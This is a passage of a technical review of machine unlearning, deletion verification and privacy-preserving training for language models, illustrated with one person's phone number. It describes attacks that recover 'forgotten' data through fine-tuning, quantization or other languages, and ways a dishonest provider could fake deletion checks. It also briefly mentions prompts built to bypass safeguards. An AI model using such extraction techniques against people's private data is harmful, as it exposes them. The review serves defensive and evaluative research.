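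Shkabrii and colleagues compared the unlearning method PINT with six older methods on eight tasks. They tried about 2,400 combinations of settings because the ranking of methods can depend on which settings researchers report. On a scale where 1 means reaching the target level of forgetting with no loss of utility, PINT averaged 0.95 and no other method exceeded 0.90. In one task, the researchers planted random noise in the training data and checked whether a statistical test could still detect it after unlearning. PINT made the noise undetectable while keeping 91% of the model's utility, and the best alternative kept 63%.

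On bioS, RMU and PINT both reduced accuracy on questions about people's occupations to roughly the level of guessing. But RMU also cut accuracy on the same people's university subjects from 99% to 19%, while PINT kept it at 97%. On a model with 70 billion parameters, PINT lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from 53.0% to 27.6%, where guessing gives 25%, and accuracy on general knowledge fell by only 0.2 points.

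Documents remain harder to unlearn. On the MUSE news task, every method Shkabrii and colleagues tried reduced the model's utility by at least a third before the model answered questions about the articles as poorly as one retrained without them. Suppressing the articles' exact wording was easier, and PINT did so while keeping 91% of the model's utility.

### How forgotten content returns

If unlearning had removed the data, harmless training could not bring it back. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested this on TOFU in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They unlearned the chosen authors from a one-billion-parameter model, then briefly fine-tuned it on either other authors only or a mixture that included the forgotten ones. They measured extraction strength, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much of the forgotten answers the model can reproduce exactly.

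| Model | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on other authors | After fine-tuning on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the authors | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| NPO | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| RMU | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.74 |

Brief fine-tuning on the forgotten authors barely changed the model that had never trained on them, so the fine-tuning was too light to teach the answers from scratch. The unlearned models must therefore still have held much of the information. RMU looked better than NPO immediately after unlearning but much worse after further training.

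Researchers disagree about which harmless data restores the most unlearned information when a model is trained on it. *BLUR* found that text on a related topic restored more than less related text. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, noticed that the related datasets in that comparison were also larger, so the models had trained on them for more steps. Once they gave every dataset the same number of steps, most of the difference disappeared, and in one case meaningless filler text restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter.

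Yoon and colleagues instead attribute the return of forgotten information to similar sentence patterns. They made a model forget the full names of some TOFU authors, then fine-tuned it. Some runs used other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. Others used questions asking for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the forgotten questions. After moderate unlearning by gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors restored none of the forgotten names, while the questions about different authors restored them within a few steps. If this holds for real data, a company that made its model forget Ana's advert could undo the unlearning by fine-tuning on strangers' adverts that end with "call me on" and a number.

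Compression can also restore forgotten content. To run a model on cheaper hardware, engineers round its parameters, for instance to 4 bits each, which allows only 16 distinct values. Unlearning methods that try to preserve the model's other abilities change each parameter only slightly, and rounding can erase such small changes. If unlearning moves a parameter from 0.31 to 0.29, for example, and the nearest permitted value to both is 0.30, the rounded parameter is the same as before unlearning. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that 4-bit rounding undid much of the unlearning in a model with 7 billion parameters, while 8-bit rounding undid much less. Unlearning by gradient ascent survived rounding but badly damaged the model.

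Newer methods only partly prevent unlearned content from returning when a model's weights are rounded. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (June 2026) kept word-for-word recall of the MUSE news articles low after rounding to 4 bits, but the model's score for knowledge of their contents rose from about 19 to 29. On the Harry Potter task, rounding did not increase either score. In some models that *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) examined, rounding did not restore the unlearned content, but further training did.

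A model can sometimes reveal supposedly forgotten information when a question is asked differently. Lizzo and Heck used the UNLEARN method to make a model forget the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark in English, then asked the same questions in other languages. The model passed in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, but failed in Hindi written in Devanagari. Bilingual reviewers had approved 96.5% of a sample of the Hindi translations, so bad translation is an unlikely explanation. The study concentrates on one method and invented facts, but it shows that a developer who tests only in English can easily miss information the model retains.

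### Methods designed to resist recovery

Chen and colleagues looked for parameters that a later user could not easily restore. Fine-tuning changes each parameter in a layer in proportion to the signal passing through it, so a parameter that is active on the forgotten text but almost inactive on ordinary text hardly changes during ordinary fine-tuning. Their pruning method, FRP, ranks parameters by this difference in activity and sets the highest-ranked ones to zero.

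On the billion-parameter model, FRP's extraction strength rose only from 0.10 to 0.13 after fine-tuning on other authors. It rose to 0.20 after fine-tuning on the mixture, because the forgotten authors' text reactivated the pruned connections. On a 14-billion-parameter model, a stronger setting lowered accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 58% to 43%, and fine-tuning on ordinary data did not raise it again. But accuracy on general knowledge also fell from 79% to 67%, a loss that few companies would accept to remove one person's data.

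Other researchers train the model to resist relearning what it has forgotten. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model unlearned with negative preference optimization (NPO) answered 74% of biosecurity questions wrongly, close to the 75% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning on 60 forgotten examples cut that error rate to 37%, but with the paper's method added, it was 64% after the same attack. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also reports that models recover forgotten data more slowly with its method than with gradient ascent or NPO, though still faster than a model retrained without that data learns it.

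Yoon and colleagues suggest a less demanding precaution, paraphrasing the forget set into many sentence forms before unlearning. This suppressed recovery from similarly worded text and made forgetting faster. To keep compression from undoing unlearning, *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* proposes training adapters, so that the changes are large enough to survive rounding. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) changes only selected layers and reports a leakage score of 11.6% under prompts designed to bypass safeguards, against 16.5% and 19.8% for two other methods. However, it found that 4-bit compression generally weakened unlearning.

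Unlearning methods that score well do not reliably resist relearning. On the two-author TOFU task, *BLADE* (2026) reports an overall score of 0.97 for its own method, as judged by a language model, compared with 0.83 for the next best and 0.64 for NPO. Both leading methods did worse after the researchers fine-tuned the models once on the forgotten authors.

An unlearned model may also seem resistant to relearning because it no longer works. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), models unlearned with RMU regained about 27 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous questions after modest fine-tuning. Some other models regained little accuracy, but their general abilities had already collapsed. Resistance scores are therefore hard to interpret without a utility score.

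### Five mismatches, tested on a phone number

Bogen and colleagues identify five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do. Ana's phone number is a useful test because it is short, exact and easy to recognise.

**Output suppression does not replace the removal of training data.** A filter leaves the number in the model's parameters, and the relearning experiments suggest that gradient ascent or NPO may too. This matters little to Ana while one company runs the model behind a good filter, but it matters much more if the company publishes the parameters.

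Removing data from the training set does not guarantee that a model will stop producing it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number, which a model that has learned the format could generate without having seen it. For Ana this risk is slight, because a model that produced her number by chance would have no basis for linking it to her. The replies that quote her advert are a bigger worry. The developer could prevent them by removing every phone number from the training data, but the model would then also lose the numbers of hospitals and helplines.

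Researchers usually judge unlearning by prompting the model, but outputs also depend on the input, so they are an imperfect test of what the model retains. Even a perfectly retrained model can repeat deleted personal data, such as a phone number, if a web search or a user supplies it. Conversely, a model that never prints the number in a thousand English test prompts may print it after compression or in another language.

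**Changing a model's parameters does not determine how people use its outputs.** An ex-partner looking for Ana might ask a chatbot which forums carried bicycle adverts in her town and how to search their archives. Almost everyone who asks these questions will use the answers harmlessly, and no change to the parameters would enable the model to distinguish this user from the others.

**Filtering and unlearning can both have unintended effects.** Blocking Ana's digits could also stop a chatbot from printing an invoice number that contains them. Training on her advert as a forget set could weaken the model's knowledge of similar adverts, much as RMU erased the university subjects along with the occupations. The filter is safer here because its mistakes are rare and an engineer can reverse them.

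### When suppression may be enough

Suppression may be enough to meet some legal duties. Bogen and colleagues point to a 2019 judgment in which the Court of Justice of the European Union held that when Google removes links about a person, it must remove them from the versions of its search engine for EU countries and prevent, or at least "seriously discourage", users there from reaching them. The ruling did not require removal worldwide, and did not necessarily require deletion from underlying storage. If regulators treated chatbots the same way, a provider could meet a request by making Ana's number very hard to obtain, and regulators would judge compliance by how much effort it took to extract the number.

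Merchant and Levy argue for the same conclusion on practical grounds. Erasure requests are numerous and arrive unpredictably, and repeated changes to a model's parameters tend to damage it. They argue that steering the output is often sufficient and less harmful.

The comparison with a search engine is incomplete, however, because Google linked to a page that somebody else published, while an AI developer copied Ana's advert and trained on it. Bogen and colleagues also note that suppression may not be a relevant remedy if the complaint is that the company used the data without consent. This applies more to Ana's health conversation than to her phone number. If she withdraws consent for the conversation, she wants the provider to stop using it, whether or not the chatbot ever repeats it. She mainly wants strangers to stop calling her number, and a filter could achieve most of that.

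Suppression also has to work against everyone who can access the model. Companies routinely sell fine-tuning to business customers, so it could well count among the reasonably likely means of extraction in the EDPB's test. If fine-tuning on a customer's own harmless adverts could make the model output Ana's number again, and the filter covered only the consumer app, a regulator would have good reason to find the filter insufficient.

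## Checking that data was deleted

If a chatbot refuses to give out Ana's phone number, the provider may have retrained its model without her post or put a filter in front of the old model. Ana can't tell which from the refusal. What would count as proof of deletion depends on what each party can examine.

| Who is checking | What they can examine | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | The chatbot's answers | The provider controls the answers |
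| A regulator or outside auditor | The parameters and training logs, if it has the power to demand them | The developer wrote the logs, and checking them takes a lot of computing |
| The developer | Everything | It has to convince others without publishing its data or its model |

### Testing the answers before and after

*SMS* (2025) counts a check as successful only if the test detects the data in the old model and fails to detect it in the new one. If a membership test couldn't find Ana's conversation before the deletion, failing to find it afterwards isn't evidence that it was deleted. With large models, tests usually can't find the data even before deletion, because even strong tests do poorly on text that a model trained on only once.

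A positive result is also hard to interpret. Suppose the model still predicts Ana's advert unusually well after the deletion. To show that the developer never removed the advert, she would need to know how often a model that had not trained on it would do the same. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that outsiders cannot work out this false positive rate for a commercial model, because they would have to retrain the model without the advert on a dataset they have never seen.

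Testers often estimate the rate on text published after the model's training instead, but newer text covers different events, so the model may predict it less well for that reason alone. Copies and discussions of the deleted text elsewhere can also mislead testers. If a developer removed every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its data, the model would still give the hero's name a much higher probability than an invented one, because so many web pages discuss him. The replies to Ana's advert could have the same effect on a small scale.

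### Planted markers

A marker chosen at random gives a false positive rate that anyone can calculate. A news site draws one identifier from a long list, hides it in an article and never publishes the others. Later it measures how probable the model finds each identifier on the list and ranks them. If the model never trained on the published one, that identifier is no more likely than the others to come near the top, so

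false positive rate ≤ k ÷ N

where N is the length of the list and k is the lowest rank that the site counts as a hit. With 1,000 identifiers and a rule that the marker must be in the top ten, the rate is at most 1%, whatever the model and however the developer trained it. The test costs little, but the tester needs the model's probabilities, which chatbot apps don't normally show.

The last seven digits of Ana's phone number already work almost like a marker. If a model ranked them first among all ten million possibilities, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. But this would show only that the model had trained on some copy of her number, perhaps in a reply that quoted it.

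Some markers can be checked by asking a model ordinary questions. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) plants passages about an invented entity and later asks the model about it. The markers survived further training, and the model memorized them better when the passages were longer, denser and more varied. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) gives a whole dataset a faint statistical pattern tied to a secret key, then looks for that pattern in the output of a model that may have been fine-tuned on the dataset. Detection can be reliable when as little as 5% of the training text carries such a pattern, according to Zhang and colleagues. A publisher could supply that much of a small fine-tuning set, but Ana's conversation would be only a tiny fraction of it.

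Markers are better evidence that a developer used data than that it deleted the data. A developer that finds the markers can remove only the markers and keep everything else, and the test will then wrongly indicate that the data was deleted.

### Passing a test without removing anything

A provider can also pass a test while keeping the information it was supposed to delete. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorts existing checks into two types and describes a way for a dishonest provider to pass each. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) focuses on checks that rely on outputs. Its attack changed only the answers that the tester would see, left the model's internal representations as they were, and passed the checks in about 97% of trials.

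Their own check compares those internal representations in the old and new models, looking for larger changes for the deleted records than for similar records that stayed. It was correct 98.9% of the time when the request covered a whole category of images and 94.9% when it covered individual records, and it rejected more than 99% of the faked deletions. The tester needs both models, the deleted records and software that reports the representations accurately. Ana has only her own record. The experiments used image classifiers, so the check's accuracy on a language model is unknown.

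### Comparing a method with retraining

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions of removal that compare a model with one retrained without the deleted data "generally not auditable", since the retrained model normally doesn't exist (a developer that had one would use it instead).

An auditor can still test a removal method on models small enough to train many times. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, did this as follows:

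1. The auditor sets aside some batches of data and randomly adds half of them to the training set.
2. A program trains a model on the result and then applies the removal method to the added batches.
3. The auditor examines only the final model and guesses which batches the program had added and removed.
4. After many runs, a formula converts the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε, the measure of leftover influence in certified removal.

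After perfect removal, the auditor would guess right half the time. Guo and colleagues mostly used an ε of 1. Values in the tens provide no practical protection.

| Method | Lower bound on ε, image classifier | Lower bound on ε, small text model |
|---|---|---|
| Model clipping, a certified method | About 0 | Not tested |
| Newton-style update | 142.5 | 4.2 |
| Further training on the retain set only | 81.5 | 16.1 |
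| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 79.5 | 0.2 |

The Newton-style method's proof doesn't cover neural networks, and the audit exposed this at once.

A high bound is strong evidence against a method because the researchers set the chance of a false alarm at 5%, but a low bound is only weak evidence that the method works. For example, model clipping's bound was about zero even with its settings relaxed to a target ε of 100,000, which would allow almost any amount of leftover influence. Auditing each uncertified method also took 60 rounds of training and removal, which would be impractical for a large language model. The audit tests only the method, so Ana would still have to trust that the developer had applied it to her data.

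### The argument that only the procedure can be proved

A regulator might ask for a complete training log, with saved copies of the model, the batch used at each step and the settings. An auditor can check the log by loading one saved copy, repeating the next step and comparing the result with the next copy. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that even if the log passes this check and no batch in it contains Ana's post, it doesn't prove that the model never trained on the post.

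1. A training step depends only on the average gradient of the batch.
2. Different batches can have almost the same average. Gradients of 1, 5 and 9 average 5, and so do 3, 5 and 7.
3. A developer that trained on Ana's post can therefore find substitute batches without it and write those into the log, leaving every saved copy of the model unchanged.
4. Auditors have to tolerate small mismatches, because the same calculation comes out slightly differently on different hardware, so the altered log passes.
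5. The same parameters are thus consistent with having trained on the post and with never having seen it, and only evidence about the procedure can show deletion.

They proved that substitutes exist for any tolerance above zero if the developer can use batches of any size and collect unlimited data. The proof doesn't show what the substitutes look like. In an experiment on a small network that reads handwritten digits, they found substitutes for batches of 1,000 examples. These reproduced the logged parameters to within about 0.000001.

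The main dispute is whether an auditor would accept a mismatch of that size. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the mismatches that arise in honest training by repeating training steps on the same and different hardware. When every example in a batch needed a substitute, the mismatches from forged steps were at least 10,000 times as large as the honest ones at two common levels of numerical precision, and about 100 times as large at a third, bfloat16. An auditor who had measured the honest mismatches would catch these forgeries.

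Ana's case is harder, because she contributes one post to a large batch. With one substitute in a batch of 100 and bfloat16, some forged steps had errors no larger than those of honest steps. The results varied widely from step to step, and a developer making several passes through the data would need a good substitute for each pass. But developers of language models may make only one pass. An auditor who repeats a random 1% of the steps then has a 1% chance of checking the step that used her post.

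Teodora Baluta and colleagues, whom Suliman and colleagues cite, would accept no mismatch when an auditor repeats the logged steps, since the same software on the same hardware should give identical results. Suliman and colleagues did find zero mismatch in that setting, but one of about 0.000001 when they repeated the steps on a different graphics chip. Under a zero-mismatch rule, an auditor without the original hardware would reject accurate logs.

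Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare the substitutes are. Under certain assumptions, the volume of data points that could replace a given record shrinks in line with

t^((d − r) ÷ 2)

where t is the auditor's tolerance, d is the number of values that describe a record and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 20, a tolerance ten times tighter makes the bound ten billion times smaller. A developer would almost never come across a substitute by chance, and one built on purpose would probably look odd enough for a statistical test to catch. This reasoning suits images better than text, which consists of separate tokens and has no volume in this sense.

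These replies deal with a developer that keeps its old model and rewrites the log. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a developer that retrains without the record but picks batches whose gradients imitate the record's. Every step in that log is genuine, so repeating the steps would not expose the imitation. An auditor could prevent this by choosing the order of the batches at random. It could also choose new starting parameters after the deletion request, so that the developer couldn't pass off the old run as a new one and would save nothing by cheating.

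Thudi and colleagues' argument therefore holds for the finished parameters, but a log can be good evidence if someone other than the developer controls the randomness. The argument also doesn't rule out exact or certified removal, because both are defined by what a procedure does. Checking either one still requires evidence that the developer ran the procedure.

### Proofs of the computation

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of the dataset without disclosing them. It then proves that each training step used the committed data. The scheme in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) has separate proofs for the original training, the unlearning and the deleted record's absence from the dataset.

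A developer has a negligible chance of producing a valid proof of a false statement, so the value of a proof depends on what it proves. According to *ZKBoost* (2026), a proof of training guarantees that the developer knows a dataset from which training produces the model. A developer could also meet that condition with carefully chosen substitute batches. It therefore has to commit to its data before it learns what the auditor will check. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) found that most of the earlier schemes it examined either left this timing unstated or trusted the developer's data or model. A proof of absence also covers only the exact record being checked. If the dataset contains Ana's advert with different spacing, or inside a reply, the developer can still produce a valid proof that the original is absent.

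Proving a training run is slow, though checking the proof is quick. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) trains only a small adapter, and proving one step took about 17 seconds, or 31 with a wider adapter. At 17 seconds a step, proving 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours. A laptop checked the final proof in under a fifth of a second. These times may be practical for a provider that wants to show it repeated its fine-tuning without Ana's conversation. Proving pretraining is much further from being practical. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives figures for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but they are sums of timings for single operations on synthetic data, with one short text per training step.

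Some newer proofs don't need more resources as the number of training steps grows. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes one that certifies how well a model performs on inputs an auditor chooses, but not whose data the developer left out.

Trusted hardware takes less computing. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a chip that the machine's owner can't read or alter, and it issues a signed report of which program it is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how Nvidia's recent chips extend this protection to the graphics processors that do most AI work. Older graphics processors lack it, so *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses a small trusted program on the main processor to supply the randomness and recheck a sample of the graphics processor's work. The signed report identifies the program but not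 the data, so the program would have to compare the dataset with a list of withdrawn records. Ana would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Evidence that contains the data

Most of this evidence includes the data that the developer is supposed to delete. A training log that an auditor can replay has to contain the batches. The check by Zhou and colleagues needs the deleted records and the old model, which may have memorised them. If the developer erases everything at once, the auditor has nothing to compare, and Ana has only the developer's assurance. Regulators have found such assurances to be false in some erasure cases.

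Ana can solve part of this by keeping a copy of her advert and supplying it for the test. An auditor could hold the old model under seal and destroy it after a fixed period, although her data would remain in it until then.

If the provider retrains without Ana's data, the log of the new run still contains everyone else's. When another person withdraws, the provider has to delete that person's records from the log, and an auditor can no longer replay the steps that used them. Each deletion weakens the provider's evidence that it removed Ana's data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this because anyone can check it without the records.

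## Limiting what is learned or handed over

Ana would have little need for proof of deletion if the model had never learned her phone number. Developers can remove personal data from a dataset before training, or train in a way that limits what the model can learn from any one record. Other methods keep the data on the user's device or hide it from the company that runs the model. These measures have to be in place beforehand, so they don't help with models that have already been trained.

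### Filtering the training data

The simplest filters use regular expressions, patterns that describe how an item looks, such as ten digits with optional spaces between them. They can find a phone number but not a name, because names have no fixed form. Other filters use a trained model that also considers the surrounding words. *The German Commons* (2025) used both kinds on its 154-billion-token corpus for training German language models. It replaced email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, bank details and web links with generic substitutes, so the sentences still make sense. It did not target names.

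Pattern matching finds personal details much faster than model-based detection. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) timed both approaches on 100 documents containing 900 personal details. Patterns took 0.2 milliseconds per document and caught 88.9% of the details, missing only the names of people given as references. Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft that combines patterns with a language-processing model, caught every detail but took 38 milliseconds per document. The Slovak part of FineWeb2, a public web corpus, has 26.5 million pages. At these speeds, one processor would need about an hour and a half to check them with patterns and eleven and a half days with Presidio. Training sets for large models are hundreds of times bigger, and Subramani and colleagues consider model-based detection too slow for them.

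Using a large language model would cost even more, an estimated $12,000 to $90,000 to classify a 400-character snippet of every Slovak page (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026, *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*).

How much a filter misses depends on what it is looking for:

- *Hardening x402* (2026) tested detection in records attached to payments by AI agents.
- *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) ran four detectors on a public set of scanned documents.
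- Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, built test documents in 25 languages and marked the most sensitive details, such as health and religion.
- de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested OpenAI's own free detector on short English sentences.

| What the filter had to find | Share found |
|---|---|
| Phone numbers in payment records | 78% with patterns, 97% with a language-processing model added |
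| Names in payment records | 0% with patterns, 55% with the model added |
| Documents with a US Social Security number | Presidio 97%, Google 93%, Amazon 77%, Microsoft Azure 70% |
| Highly sensitive details in 25 languages | Presidio 7%, OpenAI's filter 57%, GPT-4.1 74%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 77% |
| Phone numbers in short sentences (OpenAI's filter) | 92% after a clue such as "my number is", 57% before one, 32% with no clue |

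Presidio finds nearly all Social Security numbers but almost none of the most sensitive details. None of the four detectors supported seven of the eleven sensitive types recorded in the scanned documents, so people had to mark those seven by hand.

De Bourcy and colleagues report that OpenAI's filter found 98% of personal text on a standard benchmark, but warn that it does not guarantee anonymity. It found only 63% of personal details with unusual spacing. If Ana's advert ended with "call me on" and her number, the number would be one of the easier cases for the filter, but her odd spacing would make it harder to find. Health is not one of the filter's eight categories, so the filter could remove Ana's name from her conversation and leave her diagnosis.

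Filters also remove things that are not personal data. Subramani and colleagues used patterns to search the Pile, a training dataset, for US phone numbers and found about 1.28 million matches. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that only 278,000 were real. Some matches were computing constants such as 2147483647, which begins with a Dallas area code. Masking every match would also remove about a million other numbers. Subramani and colleagues did not measure how many real phone numbers the patterns missed.

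A model-based filter can be set to raise fewer false alarms, but it then misses more personal information. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, note that detectors with high benchmark scores can still flag many harmless conversations. They therefore compared detectors at settings that produce few false alarms on 100,000 real chats, where their own small detector usually found more personal information than larger ones. This suggests that better training data could reduce the computation needed for model-based filtering.

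### What audits of public datasets have found

Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pile contains about 12.6 million email addresses and 4.4 million IP addresses. About 77% of their pattern matches for email addresses were real, compared with 22% for phone numbers.

Images are harder to filter. CommonPool is a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web, and by 2025 people had downloaded it and its smaller subsets more than two million times. Its download program blurs faces by default, but users can switch this off. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 of the images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the original detector had found none, and a manual check confirmed real human faces in 854 of them. Scaled up to the whole dataset, this gives between 100 and 119 million images with unblurred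 faces, although most of the faces are small.

Hong and colleagues searched a random 0.1% of the dataset for documents and found credit cards, passports and birth certificates. They also found 168 résumés that they could match to real people's online profiles, which implies at least 136,000 such résumés in the full dataset. Some of the résumés listed the birth dates of the applicants' children.

The dataset contains links to images rather than the images themselves, so a picture that its owner takes down disappears from later downloads. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links no longer worked. The captions remain, however, and sometimes contain names.

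Removing some personal information from training data may also lead a model to memorise more of what is left, according to research cited by Hong and colleagues. A developer that filters out most phone numbers therefore still has a reason to limit what the model can learn from the ones that remain.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much the result of training can depend on any one record, whether or not a filter recognised it as personal. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set T of possible models,

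P[train(D) is in T] ≤ e^ε × P[train(D′) is in T] + δ

D and D′ can swap places, so the limit applies in both directions. If D′ is D without Ana's post, every outcome is almost as likely with her post as without it. If she withdraws the post, the developer can leave the model unchanged and still satisfy certified removal with the same ε and δ.

The guarantee also holds after any later change to the model, unless new training data contains Ana's post again. Compressing a model or fine-tuning it on strangers' adverts can bring back content it has supposedly unlearned, but neither can make a differentially private model leak more than its bound allows.

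### How private training works

The usual method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), changes ordinary training as follows:

1. The program draws a random batch in which every example has the same small chance of appearing.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each example.
3. It clips the gradients, which means that it shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
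4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to the total for each parameter.
5. It divides the result by the batch size and updates the parameters.
6. An accounting program calculates how much privacy the steps so far have used, so that training stops before the total exceeds the chosen ε.

In symbols,

clipped g = g × min(1, C ÷ length of g)

new θ = θ − η × (sum of clipped g + noise) ÷ B

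where B is the batch size and the noise for each parameter has a standard deviation of σ × C.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters that Google trained this way, with σ at about 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 examples. If C is 1 and Ana's advert, with its arbitrary digits, has a gradient of length 8, the program shrinks the gradient to length 1. The advert can then change the total for any parameter by at most 1, which is close to the size of the noise. If every example in the batch pushes one parameter by 0.001 in the same direction because they all use the same grammar, together they change the total by about 518, and the noise hardly matters. The model therefore learns what many records have in common and very little that appears in only one.

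Choosing batches at random also reduces privacy loss. VaultGemma's training data contains 13 trillion tokens in sequences of 1,024, so each sequence has only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch. Each step therefore adds very little privacy loss, and the total after 100,000 steps is an ε of 2.

### From one record to fifty

A guarantee for one record becomes weaker when it has to cover several, an effect called group privacy. If a developer trains with ε = 0.1, removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1. Each further record removed multiplies the limit by the same factor, so for 50 records it is e^5, or about 148.

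The last column of this table shows what the bound means for a membership test that wrongly flags 1% of models that never trained on the records.

| Records | ε | Largest probability ratio | Most models trained on the records that a test could flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 30 | 3 | 20 | 20% |
| 50 | 5 | 148 | 99% |

These figures ignore the increase in δ, which is about 1,400-fold for 50 records. They are upper limits, and real tests may perform much worse than these limits. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that general conversions from one record to many are usually loose, and that analyzing the particular training method can give a smaller ε.

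If 50 people withdraw one record each and the model is left unchanged, it still protects each of them separately at ε = 0.1. But it is guaranteed to resemble a model trained without any of their records only at ε = 5. A developer that promised to stay within ε = 1 of retraining would have to retrain after ten withdrawals. Deletion can also weaken the privacy guarantee. For systems that publish results continually, Kaplan and colleagues count adding a record and later deleting it as two changes, which doubles the ε for someone who joins and leaves.

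If all 50 records belong to Ana, she has much less protection than the advertised 0.1. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, gives the example of a bank account number that one person mentions in several records. Protecting each record separately may not stop a model from memorising the number.

### Protecting a person

To protect all of a person's data, the program combines their examples and clips the result as a single contribution. Developers can instead limit how many records they keep from each person, often to one. Keeping K records requires K times as much noise as keeping one for the same privacy guarantee, so developers must either discard data or accept a less accurate model.

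A chatbot provider can group Ana's conversations by her account number. A developer using a web crawl rarely knows which posts are hers, and other people wrote the replies that quote her. Sharded training has the same problem. *How to DP-fy Your Data* describes a form of differential privacy that attributes a record to several people, but someone still has to identify them.

Some providers also use conversations in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a user's message and training rewards the better ones. All of those answers depend on the message, so clipping them one at a time does not adequately protect it. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) treats the message and its answers as one record, and the noise required does not grow with the number of answers.

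VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a person. The training data could include a document up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy separately. For a document repeated seven times, the simple conversion gives an ε of 14 and a probability ratio of about 1.2 million, which is no practical protection, though most sources appeared fewer than three times. In 2025 NIST, the US standards institute, published guidelines to help organisations assess claims of differential privacy. The strength of such a claim depends on the unit it protects as well as the size of ε.

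### What private training costs

VaultGemma scored well below Gemma 3 1B, a similar Google model trained without differential privacy, and about as well as the 2019 model GPT-2. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, also had the models write encyclopedia articles and measured what share of their claims the real articles supported.

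| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Easier science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Supported claims, science articles | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Supported claims, articles about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |

The science result is striking because GPT-2 was trained before the articles were published, while VaultGemma had probably trained on them. Ramesh and colleagues also found that private training spreads a model's predictions over more possible words. When a privately trained model has not learned a fact, it tends to state a wrong one rather than leave it out.

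They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes through the data to test how often a fact must appear before a small model learns it. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of them. The dataset was tiny, and a larger one can reduce the effect of the noise, as VaultGemma's did. But the noise that keeps Ana's number out of a model also keeps out rare facts that people would want it to learn.

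Private training also takes a lot of computing power, because it uses very large batches to reduce the effect of the noise. To train VaultGemma, Google used 2,048 of its chips and combined 64 rounds of gradient calculations for each update. It also limited the model to 1,024 tokens of text at a time to make such large batches feasible. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how model size, computing power and noise affect the result, and a refined version of its method predicted VaultGemma's final training error to within 1%. Developers can therefore estimate the loss of quality before starting a full run.

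Google prompted VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, using passages from about a million training samples and found no memorised text. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised some.

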